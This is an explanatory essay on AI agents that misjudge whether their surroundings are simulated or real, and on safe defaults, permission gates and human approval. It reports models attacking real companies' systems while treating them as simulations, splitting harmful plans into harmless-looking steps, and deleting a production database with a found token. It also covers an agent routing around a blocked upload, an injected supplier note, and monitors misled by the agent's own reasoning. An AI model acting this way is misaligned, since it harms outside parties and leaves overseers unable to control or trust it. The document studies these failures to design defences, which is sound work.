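An agent's answer of "5%" can sound like reassurance, but whether 5% is low enough depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the target is real, *B* the benefit of acting if it is simulated, and *H* the harm if it is real. Acting has an expected benefit of (1 − *p*)*B* and an expected harm of *pH*. The agent should proceed only if the benefit is larger, which means

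*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

The limit falls quickly as the possible harm grows:

| Harm if the target is real | Highest acceptable probability that it is real |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of the benefit | 91% |
| Equal to the benefit | 50% |
| 19 times the benefit | 5% |
| 99 times the benefit | 1% |
| 1,000 times the benefit | 0.1% |

Nobody can measure exactly how much worse it is to break into a company than to fail an exercise. If it is 1,000 times worse, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Mythos 5's first answer, 5%, was about 50 times that limit, and its revised answer was still 10 to 20 times the limit. At 5%, the expected harm was 50*B* and the expected benefit only 0.95*B*. Proceeding at 5% would make sense only if the break-in were less than 19 times as bad as a failed exercise.

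The same rule allows an agent to take minor actions even when its environment is probably real. For example, it can read a public web page if doing so would do little harm on a real site.

An agent also has to update this probability as evidence arrives. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that its environment is real. This is generous to the simulation hypothesis, but not absurd if the agent has been told it has no internet access. If it then finds three independent clues, each ten times as likely to appear in a real system as in a simulated one, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the environment is real by ten for each clue.

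| Clues found | Odds of real to simulated | Probability that the target is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| One | 10 : 99 | about 9% |
| Two | 100 : 99 | about 50% |
| Three | 1,000 : 99 | about 91% |

With a limit of 0.1%, this agent should not have attacked even before it saw the first clue. To stay below the limit after all three clues, it would have needed to start with a probability of about one in a million, and a sentence in its instructions can't justify a probability that low.

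Bayes' rule also shows where biased reasoning enters. An agent that dismisses each clue as part of "a very elaborate simulation" is treating the clue as equally likely in both settings, so the odds never move. This is partly reasonable, because a perfect replica of the internet would produce all three clues, so they are not fully independent and the true probability would be below 91%. But a perfect replica is unlikely, and each new detail it would have to reproduce makes it less likely. Mythos 5 made a different mistake with the file for coding assistants. It treated the file as evidence for one setting, when the file was about equally likely in both.

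The starting probability can also be wrong. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may incline its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. That assumption would usually be correct in training but, like Ariane 4's alignment software, it can fail under different conditions.

One difficulty with using the rule in a real agent is that the agent can break a harmful plan into steps and judge each one separately. When questioned, Mythos 5 defended its next step by saying that registering an account was not itself the harmful act. If every step has a small *H*, every step passes, so the rule has to apply to the whole plan.

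The other difficulty is that whether the target is real may be the wrong thing to estimate. Asked at various points during the attack, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of answers that the company was real, but in 75% that it was authorized to access the company's system. When researchers asked who had granted this permission and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. A real target can be in scope, since companies hire people to test their live systems, and even a simulated target can be out of scope. It would be better to define *p* as the probability that the target is off limits.

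### Later models, and tests they can recognize

Both organizations built simulated versions of the incidents to compare models. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outside party.

| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic's test | Attempted delivery, UK test |
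|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

In the UK test, the rate was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The two columns differ partly because Anthropic counted a wider range of actions. Its test also used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behavior, so its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. In both tests, Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than the later Claude models.

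The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the models could often tell that something was artificial. A model that judges its surroundings to be simulated may attack more freely than in real ones, so the test overstates the danger. The test understates the danger if the model behaves better than usual, which may happen when it judges that someone is testing its alignment (whether it stays within its intended limits).

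In every run where a model did severe harm, it had correctly stated that at least part of its surroundings was fake, which weakens Anthropic's results. Järviniemi and colleagues found this problem was worst in GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models, including Mythos 5, so the results for Mythos 5 are easier to trust.

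The second weakness affects the newer Claude models. Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be an alignment test in only 2% of UK runs, though it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The later Claude models raised the possibility far more often, so the researchers can't tell how much of the fall from 60% to around 1% or less reflects better judgment and how much better recognition of tests.

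Some evidence points to real improvement. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 concluded more often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 that its surroundings were simulated, and that the two newer models did severe harm less often even when they had reached that conclusion. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks where the right response was to accept failure, and that version's reasoning was less biased. It had left such tasks out of the released model's final training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. It has not found a single root cause.

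Clear labels make an agent safer at work because it should know whether it is in test or production. But evaluators often don't want a model to know it is being tested, because it may then behave differently than it otherwise would. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model said the test was a simulation. That seems right after these incidents, in which a model said the real internet was a simulation too.

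### A staging task that reached production

Agents doing ordinary office work can also misjudge their setting. The nine-second deletion mentioned earlier happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used to test changes. The agent ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database, and the backups were stored with it.

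The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token for a narrow purpose, but the provider accepted it for other operations, including deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. As in the Replit case, this explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards.

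The agent knew where it had been told to work, but it misjudged what the token could reach. A clearer "staging" label on its folder would not have corrected that mistake. An agent's environment is, for practical purposes, the set of systems its credentials can change, so an agent working in a staging folder with a production token is in production.

### Labels, credentials and network boundaries

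A designer can let the agent infer its setting, tell it the setting with a label, or use credentials and network rules to limit what it can reach. In a small test of labels, Anthropic replayed parts of the run from the Opus 4.7 incident with different information added.

| Information added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| A domain record showing an established business | about 67% |
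| A banner on the system stating that it was in production and access was not permitted | about 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The domain record had almost no effect, as expected, since the model already treated the company as real. The banner and the note worked much better because they addressed what the model was allowed to do. After the banner, most of the remaining activity was reading, and the model tried to change data or get past security in only about 2% of replays. A useful environment label should therefore include what the agent may do as well as where it is, as in "Production: do not modify" rather than just "production", so that the agent has less to infer.

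Models can still ignore labels, and labels can be false. The note stopped Opus 4.7 every time, but a scope reminder given three turns earlier stopped Mythos 5 in only 40% of replays. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the false label "no internet access" was worse than no label because it gave the models a reason to dismiss what they found. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had said there was internet access.

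Credentials and network boundaries limit what an agent can do even when it misjudges its environment. If production rejects all of a staging agent's credentials, a command the agent sends there by mistake only returns an error. In the earlier notation, this keeps *A*, the settings in which a destructive command can run, inside the operating domain *D* without requiring the agent to identify *s*. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. UK AISI drew the same conclusion from its own incident, writing that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

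These boundaries depend on people setting them up correctly, which they had not done in the Anthropic incidents. No one noticed the error because everyone relied on the description of the environment. A simple precaution is to test the boundary from inside before each run by trying to reach an outside address, and to cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. Anthropic lists validating all internet access paths among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner. The PocketOS case shows the need for a similar check on credentials, including any the agent could find in nearby files.

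Monitoring can add another safeguard if the monitor does not depend on the agent's own account. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a model that reviews transcripts afterward, on the Mythos 5 run. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the reasoning included, the check had the same weakness as that of the *Royal Majesty*'s officers, who plotted the ship's position from the faulty receiver.

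Hiding the reasoning from the monitor can also make it miss incidents. For the internal research model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model's reasoning had identified the harm. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged nothing. The two results suggest running the check with and without the reasoning and investigating if either version raises a flag. As with the aircraft sensors, accepting either signal means fewer missed incidents but more false alarms, which is reasonable when a person reviews the flags afterwards.

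Some agents need access to production systems because their job is to repair them. Credentials can still limit what such an agent may delete separately from what it may read, so that a wrong guess about its environment does less damage. The agent still has to judge whether this is the right system and the right time to use the permissions it has.

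## What the system should do when its mode or setting is uncertain

An agent that can't tell whether a database is a test copy or the live one still has to do something. Designers need to choose a *safe default*, the state a system takes when it has no valid permission or can't reliably tell what setting it is in.

Computer security has had a standard answer since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of fail-safe defaults in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A system that follows this principle refuses every request except those someone has expressly allowed. They wrote that the opposite design, which allows everything except what is expressly prohibited, "presents the wrong psychological base for secure system design" (quoted in Shostack + Friends' *Friday Star Wars*).

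Their argument is based on how people discover mistakes. When a programmer forgets to allow something, a legitimate user gets a refusal and complains. But a forgotten prohibition, such as the deny rule's failure to cover some forms of `git push`, may go unnoticed because users don't normally try what they shouldn't do.

The principle concerns access to information, where a refusal changes nothing. A refusal can be more dangerous when a process is already under way.

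### Stopping a plant, a car and an airliner

Many plants can stop by themselves. Designers choose in advance the position each valve takes when it loses power or air, so nobody has to decide during an emergency. For example, a spring might close a fuel valve and open a cooling valve. But the right position depends on the process. Formosa's bottom valve had to close for one hazard and open for another, and at Bayer the methomyl kept heating after circulation stopped.

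A car on a highway has to drive to a safe state rather than just stop, because a stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer and control speed for long periods without the driver's input, at up to 130 km/h. It has been in force since 2021, and the UN lists 57 parties to it.

The system must be off whenever the engine starts. It may turn on only if the driver deliberately activates it and seven conditions hold. The conditions include a belted driver who is available to take over, suitable weather, and a road that bars pedestrians and physically separates opposing traffic. These requirements make the operating domain *D* part of the activation condition *A*, which Tesla's Autosteer did not do.

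If a condition stops holding, the car normally goes through these steps:

1. The system asks the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime.
2. Within four seconds, it makes the request more insistent.
3. If the driver hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, it begins a *minimum risk maneuver*. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s², to a standstill in the safest place it can reach.
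4. It then switches off, and the driver can't reactivate it until the next engine start.

A severe failure can trigger the maneuver immediately. For an event known in advance, such as a highway exit, the system must make the request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 meters during a ten-second wait and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s², so the request must come at least about 520 meters before the exit. The regulation also permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the maneuver.

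When the driver takes over, the system is not allowed to hand control to another function that keeps the car moving. Autopilot, which falls under different rules, left cruise control on in that situation.

Air France flight 447 had no such handover period. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on June 1, 2009, when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the 2012 report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was on a rest break. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and stalled. The crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

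Disconnecting the autopilot was defensible, because it can't fly safely on unreliable airspeed readings. But this default depended on the pilots being able to take over at once, and the BEA found that neither copilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude.

The stall warning had a worse default. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the software treated its other readings as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. A system that goes silent when it lacks valid data can make a dangerous state look normal.

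### Defaults for four kinds of agent action

A harness can end an agent's process almost instantly, but whether that is safe depends on what the agent was doing. The table therefore gives a reasonable default for each of four situations.

| Situation | Default when unsure | State left behind | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading** | Allow within the task's own files and systems. Refuse passwords and private data unless the task names them. | Nothing has changed, but the agent may hold information it could later leak. | Nobody for ordinary files. The data's owner if the agent opened something private. |
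| **Reversible change** | Save a way back, then proceed. | The new version, the old version and a record of the change | The user, in a summary afterwards |
| **Irreversible change** | Refuse until someone with authority approves this action on this target. | Unchanged | The user and the target's owner, before anything happens |
| **Interruption halfway through a migration** | Continue to the next checkpoint if that is safe. Otherwise return to the last one, or pause and block new writes. | A known checkpoint, with a list of finished steps | The user, the engineer on duty and the teams that use the database |

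An agent should be somewhat cautious even when reading, because what it finds can expand what it can do, as when the PocketOS agent came across a token. The backups were also lost in that incident, which shows why someone should test whether a change can be undone before calling it reversible.

A database migration is the hardest case. Suppose an agent is moving ten million customer records to a new database and loses its permission after six million. If the harness kills the process, some records are in the new system and some only in the old one, and the live app may be writing to either. A single database transaction would prevent this, because either every step takes effect or none does, but a large migration may run in batches for hours and not fit into one. The team then has to define checkpoints beforehand, and the agent should start a batch only if its permission will last until the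 batch ends.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness goes back to prompting the user after repeated blocked actions. If the session has no user to ask, it terminates the process instead. That limits further harm from a misbehaving agent, but it can leave a job half done. A team running migrations this way needs a separate program that detects the termination, restores a checkpoint and alerts someone.

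Agents are also built to look for another route after a refusal, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. The harness includes an instruction not to work around a block, but Claude may not follow it, so the alternative route needs its own check.

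### Asking a person

Handing an uncertain decision to a person, which was Claude Code's original default, may be less cautious than it seems. Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and later gave a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). One explanation is *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them. The acceptance rate can't prove this, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept them too.

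Anthropic tested reviewers more directly in a study with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester answered.

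The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). At these rates, about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands would pass human review, compared with about 11 for automatic review.

Using both reviewers would have helped very little compared with auto mode alone, because testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Refusing whenever either objected would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

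The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and in that model sending more actions for approval can make the result less safe. The reviewers in that work were simulated, but Anthropic's figures fit it.

The 13.6% figure warrants caution for three reasons. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and developers who are might read more carefully. Anthropic sells the product, and it published the study in the post that announced auto mode as the new default, alongside a claim that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The post also does not report false refusals for either reviewer in this study, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would score 100%.

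### What automatic review catches

In auto mode, read-only tools, commands that match narrow allow rules, and edits inside the project folder run without classifier review. Other actions go through a fast first stage that leans toward blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward approval.

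On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage cut this to 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to overwrite its history.

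In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested this weakness by giving Claude Code 128 requests that deliberately left the permitted targets or the level of risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that overstepped, partly because the classifier never reviewed edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all changes. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of those that overstepped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workloads and don't consider the two results contradictory.

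In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later used the same requests to test newer software. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones (37%). The checkers in Codex and Qwen Code missed 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively.

A likely cause was missing information, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke limits that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that other people's files were off limits. When the researchers added a sentence naming the permitted environment, owner and component, Claude Code's checker missed only 8% of the same actions, and its false blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The agents then repeated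 the full tasks with these sentences and proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user's description might be incomplete or wrong.

| Reviewer and type of command | Commands that pass, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Paid testers, clearly dangerous commands | 8.6 |
| Auto mode, the same commands | 1.1 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 8.1 |
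| Auto mode, ambiguous requests, newer version (Yang and colleagues) | 5.4 |
| Auto mode, those requests with the scope stated (Yang and colleagues) | 0.8 |

Only the first two rows compare people and auto mode on the same commands. Neither independent study measured how well people would handle ambiguous requests, so auto mode's high miss rates on those requests don't show that human review would be better.

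Yang and colleagues also tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as Claude Code's checker. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the model declined all 197 second-stage requests, and the harness treats a missing answer as a block. This fail-safe default worked as intended, but it also raised false blocks on a separate set of 224 authorized actions from 23 to 134, more than half of the set.

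Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. In a separate test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through malicious text succeeded in auto mode. Willison welcomed that result but wanted more independent confirmation.

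### Expiry, credentials, dry runs and undo

Permissions tend to accumulate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Making permissions expire reverses this buildup. Under the UN regulation, the car resets at every engine start, and a harness could likewise start each session without the elevated permissions of the last one. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI already separate one-off approvals from those that last for a session or longer.

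Safety bypasses in industrial plants usually expire after a set time, but agents are better suited to permissions that end with the task, since a timed permission could expire in the middle of a migration. Expiry also means users must approve the same permission again, which adds to approval fatigue, so it is best reserved for permissions that could do serious damage.

Separate production credentials protect data even if every reviewer makes a mistake, but someone has to decide what access each task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that grant permissions task by task. The more cautious classifier gave too little access in 21% of cases, and those tasks would have failed if the system had enforced the classifier's decisions. A team could reduce these failures by letting an agent request a missing credential and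 having a person decide only those requests.

A dry run lists what a command would do without doing it. This helps because approval prompts often show the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and linked 31 to uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. A list of the 4,000 files a command would delete is much easier to judge. However, the list can go out of date before the real run, and many tools have no dry-run option.

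When an action can be undone, an agent can continue without asking and the user still has time to object. For example, a storage provider could hold deleted volumes for a week so that users could restore them. That would probably have saved PocketOS's data with little inconvenience to anyone else. A leaked password or an email that someone has read can't be taken back, so sharing passwords and sending emails still need a check beforehand.

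### Approving the consequence

Even an accurate approval prompt can mislead if it covers only the next step. Suppose a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, but the file contains what the user said not to send.

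Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed an approval screen for such cases in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. It repeats the user's original restriction, shows the exact action and states their combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Each statement links to the recorded events behind it. They compared this screen with three others by having 80 volunteers each use one screen to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

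| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of reorganizing it is uncertain. After adjustment, the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The better screens also took at least twice as long as the short description, which would be hard to sustain over hundreds of prompts a day.

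The researchers then used the same records to block actions without asking anyone. Their gate labels each action "allowed", "violation" or "unknown" and blocks the last two. With one agent, unsafe effects fell from 43.3% of attack runs to 5.0%, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the gate received incomplete records, legitimate completion dropped to 76.7%. Unlike Flight 447's stall warning, which went silent when data was missing, the gate blocks the action. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing, which would use that person's limited attention better than having them review everything.

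### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also make decisions before the agent starts, when they have time to think. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, including reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

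One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the others, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The group that wrote rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided every action and 54% in the group helped by a model. After adjustment, the rule-writing group's rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its difference from the model-assisted group was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

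The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were set to "ask". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and no useful ones, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, so the choice was understandable. But "ask" only postpones the decision, and participants who had chosen it approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Writing a rule may have made them feel protected, but the study can't establish the cause.

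The study used broad categories, a fictional day and no real money. More people might commit if the rules were narrower, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients. Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. This would add a second option, alongside "ask", between "allow" and "never".

These studies also show how much the effectiveness of human review depends on its design. People refused 14% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, 60% of the overreaching actions when asked to approve each action in Yan's, and 76% of the unsafe requests on Hossain and colleagues' best screen. Bad requests were much more common in the last two studies, at seven in 18 and one in two, than in Anthropic's, where testers saw one in a whole session. Dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work, so the 60% and 76% figures probably overstate the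 share a developer would refuse at the end of a long day.

### Strict defaults that people switch off

The best argument for permissive defaults is that people disable strict ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* reports that developers couldn't start a large task and walk away under the old default, which required approval for every file change and shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. In the study of file incidents, 80 of the 290 reports involved actions that ran under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

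Suppose that under the strict default a careful reviewer catches 95% of the dangerous commands it sees, but a share *q* of dangerous commands occurs in sessions where the user has switched review off. The strict default then catches 0.95(1 − *q*) of all dangerous commands. If automatic review catches 89% and nobody switches it off, it catches more than the strict default once *q* exceeds about 6%. On Yang and colleagues' ambiguous requests, where auto mode caught only 46%, *q* would have to exceed about 52%. The permissive default is therefore easy to defend for plainly dangerous commands, but much harder to defend when the danger depends on limits the user never stated.

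Mistakes caused by restrictive defaults are visible and usually repairable. If the system wrongly blocks a deletion, the user can retry it, but wrongly approving one may destroy the database. The difference in harm is much smaller for reading a source file or editing a document with a saved history, where a strict default mainly produces so many prompts that people get into the habit of clicking "yes".

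Anthropic has chosen the more permissive option for most work. It began making auto mode the default in August 2026, and by November 12 interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. That advice is sound, but it relies on developers to notice when a change is high-stakes, and that judgment failed at PocketOS. If the agent's credentials excluded production by default, it would have to stop and ask before changing anything there.

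The agent should ask its remaining questions early, and they should cover more than one command. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about style or design, but the rejections show that people read plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists plan review as an alternative to approving each action. An agent that asks at the start "Whose files may I delete, and in which environment?" obtains the limits that Yang and colleagues found missing, while the user is still paying attention.
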